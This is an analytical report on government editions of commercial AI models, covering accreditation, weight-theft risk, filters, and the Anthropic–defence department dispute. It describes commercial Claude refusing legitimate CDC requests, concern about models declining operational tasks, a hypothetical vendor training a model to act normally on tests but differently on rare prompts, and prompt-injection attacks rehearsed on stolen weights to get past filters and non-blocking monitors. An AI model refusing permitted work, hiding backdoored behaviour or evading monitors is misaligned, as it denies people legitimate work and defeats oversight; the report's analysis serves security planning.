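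Google's delays are harder to measure because its guide doesn't give a date for each model. The guide carries a review date of 24 September 2026, but Google must have edited the list later, because it includes Claude Haiku 5.5, which Amazon added to its cloud on 7 October, and Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released to all customers in October. The list doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, all of which Google made generally available between 9 and 18 November. Google may still have been clearing those four for government use, or it may not have updated the page.

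### Features missing from the government editions

The government editions differ more visibly in features than in models. Most of the missing features are parts of the application, such as a phone app or live web access, that a vendor must put through assessment or rebuild for government use.

| Edition | Missing or restricted |
|---|---|
| Claude for Government | No web or mobile access |
| ChatGPT under FedRAMP | Only the basic chat mode on the web; no live web search; iPhone access through a browser only |
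| OpenAI's government API | No image, speech, transcription, live-conversation or life-science models; a shorter list of functions |
| GPT-4.1 in Azure Government | No access to its full context window of about a million tokens |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in AWS GovCloud | No worldwide routing of requests |
| Gemini for Government at FedRAMP High | No authorisation for the prompt gallery, grounding with Google Search or Maps, Imagen and Veo, or personalisation and memory |
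| Gemini for Government at IL4 | The same gaps, and a pending defence review of Deep Research, the agent builder, Canvas, Projects, Skills and the connectors to email and file storage |

Some of these restrictions change the information available to the model. ChatGPT's government web search relies on pages that OpenAI has already indexed and stored, so an employee who asks about a recent event may get an older account than a commercial user would, even though the model's weights are the same. The government API also doesn't support fine-tuning, so agencies can't use it to produce their own weights.

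Google's restrictions differ from the others in that many are not technically enforced. Its guide lists features that lack authorisation but remain available in an agency's project, and explains how to switch them off one at a time. Some can't be switched off, and for those Google recommends a risk assessment and tells agencies to train their staff not to use them. Two agencies with the same edition may therefore have different features available, depending on how carefully their administrators followed the instructions.

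Sales material can also advertise features that the accreditation doesn't cover. When GSA, the agency that negotiates federal purchasing, announced Gemini for Government in August 2025, it promised video and image generation and named Veo, Google's video model. The current guide includes instructions for turning Veo off. Agencies at FedRAMP High can still generate images with another Google tool, Nano Banana.

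These gaps close quickly. Until July 2026, Claude for Government lacked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Claude Cowork, which handles files and office tasks. Anthropic then added both in a public test version, and by September Carlson was planning general availability within weeks. Agencies also get some features that commercial customers might not expect. Claude for Government keeps conversation history on the agency's own device, records administrators' actions in an audit log and stops spending at a prepaid limit. Anthropic's staff also need a second person's approval for sensitive operations.

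### What a shared model name leaves open

Vendors don't name models consistently enough for the names to show whether two editions have the same weights, and different names can belong to the same model. For example, AWS (2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 as the same model as Fable 5, but without the safety classifiers, which are a type of external filter. AWS (2026) also calls Mythos 5.1 "the same underlying model" as Fable 5.1, with its full abilities in cybersecurity and biology retained. This description is more ambiguous because a company might limit such abilities with filters or further training, and only further training would change the weights.

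OpenAI uses the Daybreak name for two different models. According to Amazon, Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model trained for security work, while Daybreak Blue is GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for defenders. Someone who knows only that an agency uses "Daybreak" can't tell whether it has the public Sol weights. Google sells similar variants under identifiers such as gemini-4-neon-cyber-permissive. It describes them as versions of its ordinary models for defensive cybersecurity but doesn't specify whether they differ in their weights or their filters.

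A government edition can have the same model name and snapshot date as the commercial one and still work differently. Azure Government has the same GPT-4.1 snapshot as the commercial cloud, but an ordinary government deployment accepts at most 128,000 tokens at a time. If an agency's document is longer than that, its software has to cut or split the text, which may make the answer worse even though the weights are the same. AWS runs OpenAI's models on its own inference engine. If that engine rounded the weights differently from OpenAI's servers, the model would still have the same name.

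An agency can also create a difference by fine-tuning the model itself. Google made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November 2026. An office that trained the model on its own records would have a fine-tuned version, though its staff might well still call it Gemini.

These possibilities are reasons to ask vendors better questions, but they don't make hidden government weights likely. Separate weights would mean separate testing and another model to update with every release, for customers who mostly want what businesses already have. Vendors also have a commercial reason to advertise customisation, as Anthropic does with Claude Gov, so their silence about the other editions is some evidence that those editions use the commercial weights.

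The defence department's ChatGPT Mil is on an unclassified portal, but that is not enough reason to assume that it runs the public weights, because OpenAI calls the product custom.

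## What separate hosting and accreditation change

An agency that runs the commercial weights in a government cloud gets the same model with tighter restrictions on who can reach the servers and where records of the model's use are kept. Outside assessors check that these restrictions work.

AWS GovCloud has the clearest separation among the unclassified options. AWS keeps GovCloud's two regions, each a cluster of data centres, apart from its commercial ones. Customers need a separate account with its own credentials, so a stolen password for a commercial AWS account doesn't work there. US citizens on US soil run the service. Logs and encryption keys stay in the region unless the customer moves them.

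An agency that manages its own encryption keys can use them to protect its documents and stored conversations, but not the model. The vendor owns the model's weights, and in ordinary hosting the host has to load them onto its processors unencrypted before the model can answer.

Whether a vendor trains on an agency's data depends more on the contract than on where the data is hosted. OpenAI's promise not to train on federal customers' data applies wherever the servers are.

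Google relies more on software than on separate buildings. Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview* describes its FedRAMP High-certified service as a "public cloud". Agencies turn on Assured Workloads, a set of controls that keeps their data in chosen locations and limits which Google staff can handle it. The government's part of the cloud is a restricted area inside shared data centres, so the copy of Gemini that answers a federal employee may also serve a bank.

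### Claude for Government inside Palantir's boundary

Getting a new cloud service through FedRAMP High usually takes a long time. Anthropic shortened the process by putting Claude for Government on FedStart, Palantir's platform for letting other software companies use its accredited environment. Anthropic describes the result as a dedicated government environment inside Palantir's FedRAMP High boundary. The boundary covers everything the assessors have to examine, including servers, networks, software and staff procedures. Agencies can find the product in FedRAMP's public catalogue under "Palantir Federal Cloud Service – Supporting Services".

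Palantir is responsible for the environment, and Anthropic for the application and the model. The agency's own security officials decide whether the package is good enough for their data. The main appeal is that they can start with documents assessors have already reviewed, but they must also accept the package's limits. For example, data under American arms-export rules has to go to Claude in GovCloud because Palantir's environment for Claude isn't accredited at IL5.

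It is less clear where the weights are. Anthropic says that sign-in and inference (the calculation that produces an answer) "run through" the FedRAMP High boundary when an employee uses Claude Code. Palantir's federal service depends on the large cloud companies' data centres. Claude for Government might have its own weight file, or it might pass requests to a copy that another accredited host already runs. The employee would get the same answer either way, but a separate weight file would give a thief another copy to steal.

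### What accreditation assesses

FedRAMP's High baseline is a list of roughly 400 security requirements from a catalogue that NIST, the US standards agency, maintains. They cover, for example, who can log in, what the provider records and encrypts, how fast it repairs known flaws, how it screens its staff and how it would recover from a break-in. An independent assessor (Coalfire, in Google's case) checks the evidence, and the provider has to keep reporting afterwards. The defence department adds its own requirements at each Impact Level.

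An assessor can do all this without querying the model. The weights are a large file on the provider's disks, and the assessor can check who has permission to read it and whether the disks are encrypted. The result is the same whichever training run produced the weights. As Anthropic tells agencies, their compliance therefore comes from the hosting platform.

The same Claude model can have a different accreditation status depending on where it is hosted. It has none on Anthropic's own API, but has FedRAMP High and IL5 in AWS GovCloud. In AWS's ordinary East and West regions, Bedrock supports FedRAMP Moderate. According to Anthropic, buying a product through AWS's online marketplace doesn't change its status.

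Google's certifications likewise don't rate Gemini itself. Google Cloud has had its High certification since December 2019, four years before the first Gemini model came out, and Google later brought Gemini for Government under it. Since January 2026 the product has also had a separate certification at the Low baseline, which covers a different package.

AWS's model-by-model authorisation in GovCloud is probably still a judgement about the service, although it looks like an exception, and it would not require a different weight file. A government cloud can pass every check with an exact copy of the commercial cloud's weight file.

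### Why a well-guarded copy doesn't protect the others

Accreditation does make it harder to steal weights from the accredited servers. A thief, however, needs only one copy and can choose where to look. Suppose a vendor has n copies of a model, and pᵢ is the chance that someone steals copy i within a year. If the thefts are independent of each other, the chance of losing at least one copy is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

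If a vendor hosts ten commercial copies of a model, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of theft (an illustrative figure), the chance that at least one is stolen is about 9.6 per cent. Adding an eleventh copy in a government region, with half the theft risk of each commercial copy, raises the overall chance to about 10.0 per cent. Even if the government copy could not be stolen, the overall chance would stay at 9.6 per cent.

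The risks to different copies aren't independent, since a corrupt employee or a stolen credential at the vendor might expose several at once. This changes P, but P can never be lower than the risk to the worst-guarded copy. Copies are also hard to count, since each of the tens of thousands of servers that loaded Claude 3 had at least part of the weights in memory.

How well the accredited environment is secured matters a great deal for agency documents, stored conversations and logs, because they exist only inside it. It also matters, to a lesser extent, for custom weights. If the only copies of a Claude Gov model are Anthropic's own and those in the government's regions, securing the government's copies removes much of the risk.

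### Classified and air-gapped copies

Classified clouds, such as AWS's Secret and Top Secret regions, take the separation further by staying off the public internet. An approved transfer copies the model weights from the unclassified side, where the original file remains. Anthropic trains its Claude Gov models before supplying them to the government or its contractors, so it has the weights before the classified network does. Someone could steal them from Anthropic without access to a classified system.

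An air-gapped system has no connection to outside networks. Google sells an air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud as racks of servers for the customer's own building. The racks never need to connect to Google's cloud, even for maintenance. Google made Gemini available on this hardware in 2025. Operators install a new version by bringing in the files after any checks the customer requires.

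This arrangement puts Google's weights in a building that Google doesn't control. To protect them, Google and Nvidia use confidential computing, in which the processors keep the model and the prompts encrypted everywhere except in a protected area of the chip. If the design works, neither an operator with full access to the machines nor someone who steals the disks can read the weights. OpenAI avoided the problem in its defence deal by keeping its models in the cloud.

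An air gap makes the weights harder to reach but doesn't change them. If Google installs a commercial version of Gemini on a disconnected rack, a thief who has taken the same version from an ordinary data centre has the same weights. Whether an attack developed on the stolen copy could reach the disconnected system depends on what documents and other inputs that system receives.

### Who can alter or switch off a deployed copy

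The defence department's dispute with Anthropic began over permitted uses, but it also produced the most detailed public account of who controls a model on a classified network. Emil Michael set out the government's fears in a four-page memorandum of 2 March 2026, warning that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. He also worried about "drift", meaning that the model could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

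Anthropic replied in court that it has no such power. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that once Claude is running in the department's classified environments, the company can't access it, see how anyone uses it, or operate the filters or monitoring systems there, so it can influence the model only before deployment. The company limited this claim to "existing arrangements", which doesn't rule out a different set-up.

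In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin wrote that the government had backed away from the idea that Anthropic had backdoor access. She found nothing in the government's files that described, even at a high level, how Anthropic might get in. The evidence that Anthropic couldn't get in came from Anthropic itself, which has an obvious interest in the answer. But the government had good reason to contradict that evidence and could inspect its own systems, and it offered no rebuttal.

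Lin's order also describes how the department replaces a model:

1. Anthropic trains a new model. It can't patch the old one the way a company patches ordinary software.
2. It hands the model to the department or to a main contractor.
3. The cloud provider and the department run security tests. They also give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with baselines and with human answers.
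4. If the model passes, the department approves it for use.

Anthropic doesn't run or supervise the tests and can only respond to feedback. No new data enters the weights between replacements, so they stay fixed and drift in Michael's sense can't happen. The model may still become less useful as its knowledge becomes outdated.

The federal appeals court, which upheld a designation under a different law by two votes to one, considered the next version of the model instead. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority answered Anthropic's point about the missing kill switch by saying that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. The majority added that the department can't rely on AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had made a similar point at the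 hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* quotes him as saying that the AI of three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today".

The majority also took seriously the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Refusal training changes a model's weights, so a model could fail in this way, by declining a task, even on a network that its maker can't reach.

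The two courts' views of the technology are compatible, because Anthropic can't touch a model already running on a classified network but does decide how the next one will behave. The courts differ mainly over the law. Lin applied a statute about adversaries who sabotage or subvert a system. The appeals court read the broader 2018 law to cover any manipulation that could deny the government a product's function, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law required deliberate and deceptive acts. On 13 October 2026, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it.

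How serious the worry about later versions is depends on what the department's tests can catch. Lin pointed out that the government's files didn't explain why testing before deployment would miss drift or hidden biases. A reasonable explanation is that tests cover only the prompts that testers think of, and a vendor could in principle train a model to behave normally on those and differently on a rare one. But this risk applies to every company that sells the government a closed model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box", and its remaining argument against Anthropic was about trust.

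Other contracts give the vendor more of a role. OpenAI's classified deal, for example, leaves OpenAI in control of the filters. A vendor may still be involved when a network is cut off from the internet.

| Deployment | Can the vendor see how people use it? | Who can change or stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude on Anthropic's commercial service | Yes, through safeguards that work in real time | Anthropic, at any moment |
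| Claude Gov on the defence department's classified systems | No | The department and its contractors, who also test any replacement |
| OpenAI's models on the defence department's classified networks | At least partly, since OpenAI runs the filters | OpenAI can update the filters |
| Gemini on air-gapped hardware | Not over a network | The operator, by bringing in new files |

### What isolation means after a theft

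A classified network that is isolated from Anthropic is also isolated from anyone who has broken into Anthropic. An intruder who controlled the company's servers could copy weights and perhaps tamper with a model still in training, but could not change a copy that the government had already installed. This advantage for the department doesn't depend on trusting the vendor.

With separate hosting, the vendor can't help much when something goes wrong. On the commercial service, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes block it. If thieves used stolen weights to work out a new attack and then tried it on the public service, Anthropic would have some chance of noticing the pattern and could tighten its filters for everyone. Claude Gov has a more limited monitor, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. It records a risk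 score for each prompt but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't read the scores, so only people on the government's side could notice an attack there.

Replacing a compromised model would also be slower. *'Way out of line'* (Hale, 2026) reported that Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users in June 2026 after a US government order. A vendor can withdraw models from its own servers, but a copy on a classified network of the kind Anthropic described in court would keep running until the government's operators shut it down. Withdrawing a model doesn't erase a stolen copy, but it makes the copy less useful for rehearsing attacks because the live service no longer runs the same weights.

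Even if the vendor has a new model ready, the department has to go through delivery, testing and approval again before it can replace the old one. Its attempt to drop Claude gives a rough idea of how slow large changes can be. In March it ordered Claude removed within 180 days, and on 10 September about a tenth of the classified work was still on it. Replacing a stolen model with a new version from the same vendor should take less time, because changing vendors is harder. An emergency might speed things up further, and the department could switch the model off while it waited, if the work could continue without it.

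The wait matters because a thief who has stolen a model can rehearse attacks on an exact copy for as long as the government runs that version. Azure Government keeps its GPT-4.1 snapshot a year longer than the commercial cloud does, so a thief with that snapshot could do this until October 2027.

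## Safeguards that differ for government users

Vendors use the word "safeguards" for several kinds of protection, only one of which is part of a model's weights. A thief who practices attacks on stolen weights therefore does not face most of the protections that surround the model in use. Vendors set several of these protections differently for government customers.

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic trains the model to behave well, runs software that detects and sometimes interrupts harmful use, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. As a fourth safeguard, vendors check who some customers are and relax the software's limits for those who pass.

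| Safeguard | Where it is | Does a thief of the weights get it? | A documented difference for government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | Yes | Claude Gov declines fewer requests that involve classified material |
| External filter | On servers run by the vendor, the host or the customer | Only by stealing the filter as well | Google tells IL4 customers to turn off its Model Armor filter |
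| Verified access | In the settings of the customer's account | No, and a thief doesn't need it | Vetted public-sector security teams can use Mythos 5.2 in GovCloud |
| Contract terms | In the agreement with the customer | No, and they don't bind a thief | Anthropic allows some agencies to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis |

### Refusals that come with the weights

Refusal training is the one safeguard that stays with a model when its weights are stolen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 suggests what this training does on its own. Mythos 5.1 has looser filters than Fable 5.1 on subjects such as hacking, and the card at one point describes it as having "no safeguards". Mythos 5.1 still refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, so those refusals probably came from the weights.

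The training has gaps, and Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. It did better in Anthropic's chat application, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. Someone who stole only the weights would not have those instructions, so the stolen model would be slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests than the one the public uses.

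A thief might also take a version that the public never sees, such as the "helpful-only" version with no safeguards that Anthropic produces during training. Outside evaluators may test a model with harmlessness training, without it, or both. A helpful-only model would refuse very little, and its weights differ from those of the released model, so it would be a poor guide to which requests a government deployment declines.

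Refusals can get in the way of legitimate government work. In 2025, commercial Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using it instead of a Claude Gov model. Anthropic worked with partner companies and the government to fix this. The district court's order doesn't specify whether the refusals came from training or from a filter. The fix suggests a filter or a setting, since changing the training would have meant supplying a new model.

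### Filters around the model

Fable 5 has the best-documented set of external filters. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to distil the model. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user gets a notice. At launch this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

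When Anthropic set the cybersecurity classifiers to block flagged requests outright, Fable 5 made no progress on the company's offensive hacking tasks, although nobody in that test was trying to evade the classifiers. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

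Someone running a stolen copy of Fable 5 would get the hacking help that the classifiers block for the public, except where the model's training led it to refuse.

Government customers can have fewer filters than businesses because a filter is still awaiting security authorisation, rather than because they are trusted more. Model Armor is Google's service for screening what goes into and comes out of a model, including for prompt injection. Google Cloud's deployment guide lists it as authorised at FedRAMP High but still under review at IL4 by the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the defence department's networks. Google therefore tells IL4 customers to remove Model Armor's templates from their applications and then disable its API. Until the review ends, a defence office has to work without the filter, even though a civilian agency whose data is no more sensitive can keep it.

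The removal of Model Armor, Google's filter for Gemini, is a side effect of accreditation. The filter reads everything a user sends and everything the model returns, so assessors have to clear it like any other service that handles the data. As with Google's other unauthorised features, each administrator has to switch it off. Doing so does not change Gemini's weights and may leave other protections in place.

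### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic sells the same model weights under two names, Fable and Mythos, with different safeguards. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes them as "two configurations" that share "identical model weights". This rules out a difference in training, which AWS's description of Mythos 5.1 had left possible. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) uses the less specific phrase "the same underlying model" for the current pair, but nothing suggests that the company changed its method between September and November.

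Anthropic can also adjust the filters subject by subject. It planned a programme to give selected biology researchers Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, which scans code for weaknesses and suggests repairs. Every Claude Enterprise customer can use it, though few could get direct access to Mythos 5.1.

What the safeguards block also changes between releases. Fable 5.1 lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code. Its classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but still more than those of Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. A government edition with older filters could therefore behave differently from the public product even if both use the same weights.

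Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, so anyone who steals Fable has also stolen Mythos. Anthropic restricts Mythos to vetted organisations because of what it can do without filters, and a thief with the public model's weights would have those abilities.

### Access for verified security teams

Since 30 November 2026, vetted public-sector security teams have been able to use Mythos 5.2 through Amazon Bedrock in GovCloud. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) says this is the first time Mythos has been available in GovCloud, and that GovCloud is the first region where approved customers can use it with data covered by U.S. arms-export rules. Approved teams also get Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 for security work.

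They apply through a scheme that commercial customers use as well. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, and the filters on the models loosen with each:

| Tier | Work it covers | Limit on approved users |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests and the development of attack tools | 75 |
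| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | 25 |

Government teams are not approved automatically. A government red team, which attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses, must name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test beforehand. It must also show evidence of skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted report. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. Every tier bans some activities, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic warns that the model may refuse even approved users' requests for work that their tier allows.

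According to the help page, approved customers must also let their data be retained for monitoring, with some exemptions, and access on Bedrock depends on Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. This arrangement will let eligible organisations keep that data in cloud infrastructure they control.

An administrator can grant a tier to only some staff. Opus 5.5 may then fully answer one employee's question and refuse the same question from a colleague at the same agency, although the weights are identical.

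An attacker without the model weights might well want to steal a login to a Red Team account, which gives hacking help with fewer filters and no need for expensive processors. To address this risk, Anthropic requires approved organisations to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 even the lowest tier must use login methods that resist phishing.

### What the contract permits

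Contract terms are the easiest safeguard to change, and Anthropic and the defence department fell out over them. When Anthropic first offered Claude 3 models to American intelligence agencies, it wrote exceptions into its usage policy for carefully selected government bodies. These bodies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, for example to combat human trafficking, identify covert influence campaigns or warn of possible military activity. The bans on disinformation, weapons design, censorship and malicious cyber operations still applied to them.

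The exceptions grew, and by January 2026 the policy for the defence department's suppliers also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the district court. The limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare remained throughout. The court called the policy a "purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

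A contract can permit work that the model declines. For example, the model could refuse to help with offensive cyber operations that an analyst's agency may lawfully run, because the refusal is trained into its weights. The model can also do work that the contract forbids, such as summarising surveillance records, if its training doesn't lead it to refuse.

In autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two limits. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. In February he gave Anthropic a deadline and threatened either to designate the company a supply chain risk or to compel it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act, which lets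 the government direct private industry.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive gave different reasons for the two limits. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them on a huge scale into a picture of anyone's life. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly practical. He accepted that they might prove critical to national defence, but thought today's models too unreliable to run them.

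The department argued that a vendor should not control its decisions. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions that would require officials to call the company for permission in real time. If he described the offer accurately, his worry about delay during an operation was reasonable. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy.

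On 27 August 2026 Judge Lin decided most of the claims in Anthropic's favour, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She noted that the department had raised no security concern about the restrictions while they were in force and had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. She also wrote that the department was free to choose its vendors. In September an appeals court upheld the other designation, finding that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's responsibility, according to Clearinghouse.

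Under either ruling, the department can decline to buy a model whose contract limits how it may be used. The rulings conflict on what further action it can take against a company that insists on such limits. Neither ruling required any change to Claude's weights.

### How OpenAI combined contract and filters

OpenAI's deal for classified networks includes the wording the department wanted. The contract language that OpenAI published allows the department to use its system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. OpenAI says the deal still enforces three red lines. Two limit domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, as Anthropic's two did, and the third excludes high-stakes automated decisions.

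OpenAI relies on its control over the deployment to reconcile the two. It says that running and updating its own classifiers lets it check independently whether anyone has crossed a red line. The Standard's *OpenAI details layered protections in US defense department pact* quotes the company as keeping "full discretion over our safety stack". OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

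That claim is plausible for filters, since Anthropic had no working filter of its own on the department's classified systems, but it is harder to assess for outcomes. A classifier processes the text of a request and perhaps the accompanying documents. It may detect an order to choose a target, but a request to match two lists of phone numbers looks the same whether the lists come from a lawful foreign investigation or a sweep of Americans. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press later published, though he was writing about a rival that had just won the business.

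Google has its own agreement for classified networks, which also contains an "any lawful use" clause if officials followed Hegseth's January instruction. Such a clause would determine what the department may ask Gemini to do, but would not cover the model's weights or filters.

### Whether looser safeguards mean a different model

If a government edition refuses less than the public product, that is weak evidence that the vendor built a special model, because vendors have loosened safeguards both with and without changing the weights. Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's Daybreak Blue are public models with looser safeguards, whereas Daybreak Red and Claude Gov are customised models.

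Bayes' rule shows how little the observation adds. Let D mean that the edition has different weights, S that it has the same weights, and L that it refuses less than the public product:

P(D | L) / P(S | L) = [P(D) / P(S)] × [P(L | D) / P(L | S)]

Suppose, for illustration, that one government edition in ten has altered weights, that nine in ten of the altered editions refuse fewer requests than the public version, and that half of the unaltered ones also refuse fewer because the vendor relaxed their filters. Fewer refusals are then 1.8 times as common among altered editions, so finding that an edition refuses less raises the probability that its weights were altered from 10 per cent to about 17 per cent.

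The way a request fails can help show whether a government edition has different filters or different weights. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the user is told that another model has answered. When the refusal comes from training, the model writes it. If a public product shows a classifier notice and the government edition answers the same question, a removed filter is enough to explain the difference. If Mythos, with its cybersecurity filters relaxed, still declines a hacking question that a government edition of the same version answers, the case for altered weights is stronger, though a different system prompt or some other filter could also explain the difference.

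### A missing filter and an unseen one

Removing a filter takes away a barrier for an attacker. But if the attacker has never seen a filter, stolen weights won't help them get past it, because the weights file doesn't show what the filter blocks.

Suppose the attacker plants text in a document that an agency's model will read. If the text passes the filter with probability f and the model then follows it with probability m, the attack succeeds with probability s = f × m. Stolen weights let the attacker test and improve the text in private, which raises m. As an illustration, m might be 10 per cent for untested text and 80 per cent for text refined using the weights.

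| | Filter passes one attack in ten | No filter |
|---|---|---|
| Untested attack | 1% | 10% |
| Attack rehearsed on stolen weights | 8% | 80% |

Rehearsal makes the attack eight times as likely to succeed in both columns, but this adds 7 percentage points with the filter and 70 without it. Theft therefore does the most damage where no filter remains. This calculation is simplified, since a filter may flag rehearsed text more often than ordinary writing, or less often if the attacker also works on avoiding detection.

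Repeated attempts can eventually get past a filter. If each attempt has an independent 8 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tries 20 times has about an 81 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. However, the filter would block most of those attempts, and someone monitoring them could respond. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to find new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests.

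What a filter screens for matters as much as how strict it is. Fable's classifiers screen for hacking and biology, so relaxing them does little to help someone who wants a hijacked model to leak a personnel file. But relaxing them could make some hijackings more serious. If planted text took over a security team's Mythos agent, the attacker would control a model that can write working attacks, with fewer filters to stop it. A prompt injection filter such as Model Armor targets planted text more directly, but IL4 customers have to turn Model Armor off.

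Attackers can study some filters through public products. Anyone can subscribe to Fable and learn from its notices which requests set off the classifiers. Anthropic simulated this with an automated attacker that had 400 turns and could rewind whenever a classifier blocked it. Google sells Model Armor to ordinary cloud customers, so an attacker could study the product, though not a particular agency's settings.

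Since Claude Gov's monitor can't block anything, an attacker who had the model's weights and could get text into its input would face only its training, its system prompt and whatever checks the department added. OpenAI's classified deployment has filters that outsiders can't query and that OpenAI can update after a theft without replacing the model.

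## Models fine-tuned for national security

Anthropic is the only vendor that says it trained its government edition, Claude Gov, further for government work. Someone who stole a commercial Claude model would therefore not have Claude Gov's exact weights, but they might have something very close. How close depends on which model Anthropic started from and how much training it added, and Anthropic has disclosed neither.

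### What Anthropic has disclosed

When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, agencies at the highest level of national security were already using it, and only people working in classified environments had access. Anthropic said it had built the models on feedback from these customers. It claimed that they refuse less often when a request involves classified information, and that they are better at understanding intelligence and defence documents, at the languages and dialects national security agencies need, and at interpreting cybersecurity data for analysts. It gave no test scores to support these claims.

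Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), from its lawsuit against the government, is better evidence than the word "custom". In it, the company's lawyers wrote that Claude's defence uses included work on "a custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks". They had good reason to be accurate, since the department had tested the models itself and could have contradicted them. Still, they were writing a legal argument rather than a technical description, and they made mistakes, such as a footnote that dates the announcement of Claude Gov to June 2026, three months after they filed the complaint.

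The four improvements probably took different amounts of training. Research on open models has found that a small change to the weights can make a model refuse less. Anthropic said Claude Gov is "less prone to refuse" on classified documents, military operations and threat analysis. Dialects are harder because a system prompt can't teach a model a dialect that barely appeared in its training data. Anthropic would have needed a lot of text or speech transcripts, and this training may account for most of the difference between Claude Gov and its parent model.

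Anthropic has not linked any Claude Gov version to a commercial one, so the parent could be any of several models. Agencies were using Claude Gov by early June 2025, only about two weeks after Claude Opus 4 went on sale. This makes an older parent more likely for the first versions, although Anthropic could have begun fine-tuning Opus 4 before its release. The commercial range had reached Opus 4.6 by February 2026 and has been updated several times since. Anthropic supplies the government with new versions too, but has published no schedule.

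A model can reproduce passages from its training text, so if Anthropic had trained its national security models on secret documents, it would presumably have had to do so on a classified system and protect the finished weights as secret too. It could have kept the weights on its ordinary servers if it had trained on declassified reports or on invented documents with realistic classification markings. Anthropic has disclosed only that customer feedback shaped the models.

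### OpenAI's custom models

OpenAI offered custom models days after Anthropic's announcement, but gave less detail. When it launched OpenAI for Government in June 2025, it listed them separately from ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Gov, so they are probably distinct from both. It did not name any custom model or a customer for one.

The first contract under the programme is weak evidence of how much the government models differ from the public ones. It was a pilot with the defence department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's examples of its purpose were mostly administrative, such as improving how service members and their families get health care and making data on programmes and purchases easier to examine, though they also included cyber defence. A commercial model with access to the right records could do most of this. OpenAI was also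 working with the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories, which do much of America's nuclear weapons research, but described what it was deploying there only as "OpenAI models".

The same office gave similar agreements to Anthropic, Google and xAI, with the same ceiling for each. Anthropic said its agreement would eventually produce a prototype AI service designed specifically for the department, which could have meant new weights or only a new application. OpenAI's promise of a custom ChatGPT for GenAI.mil could also mean either.

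| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's custom national security models |
|---|---|---|
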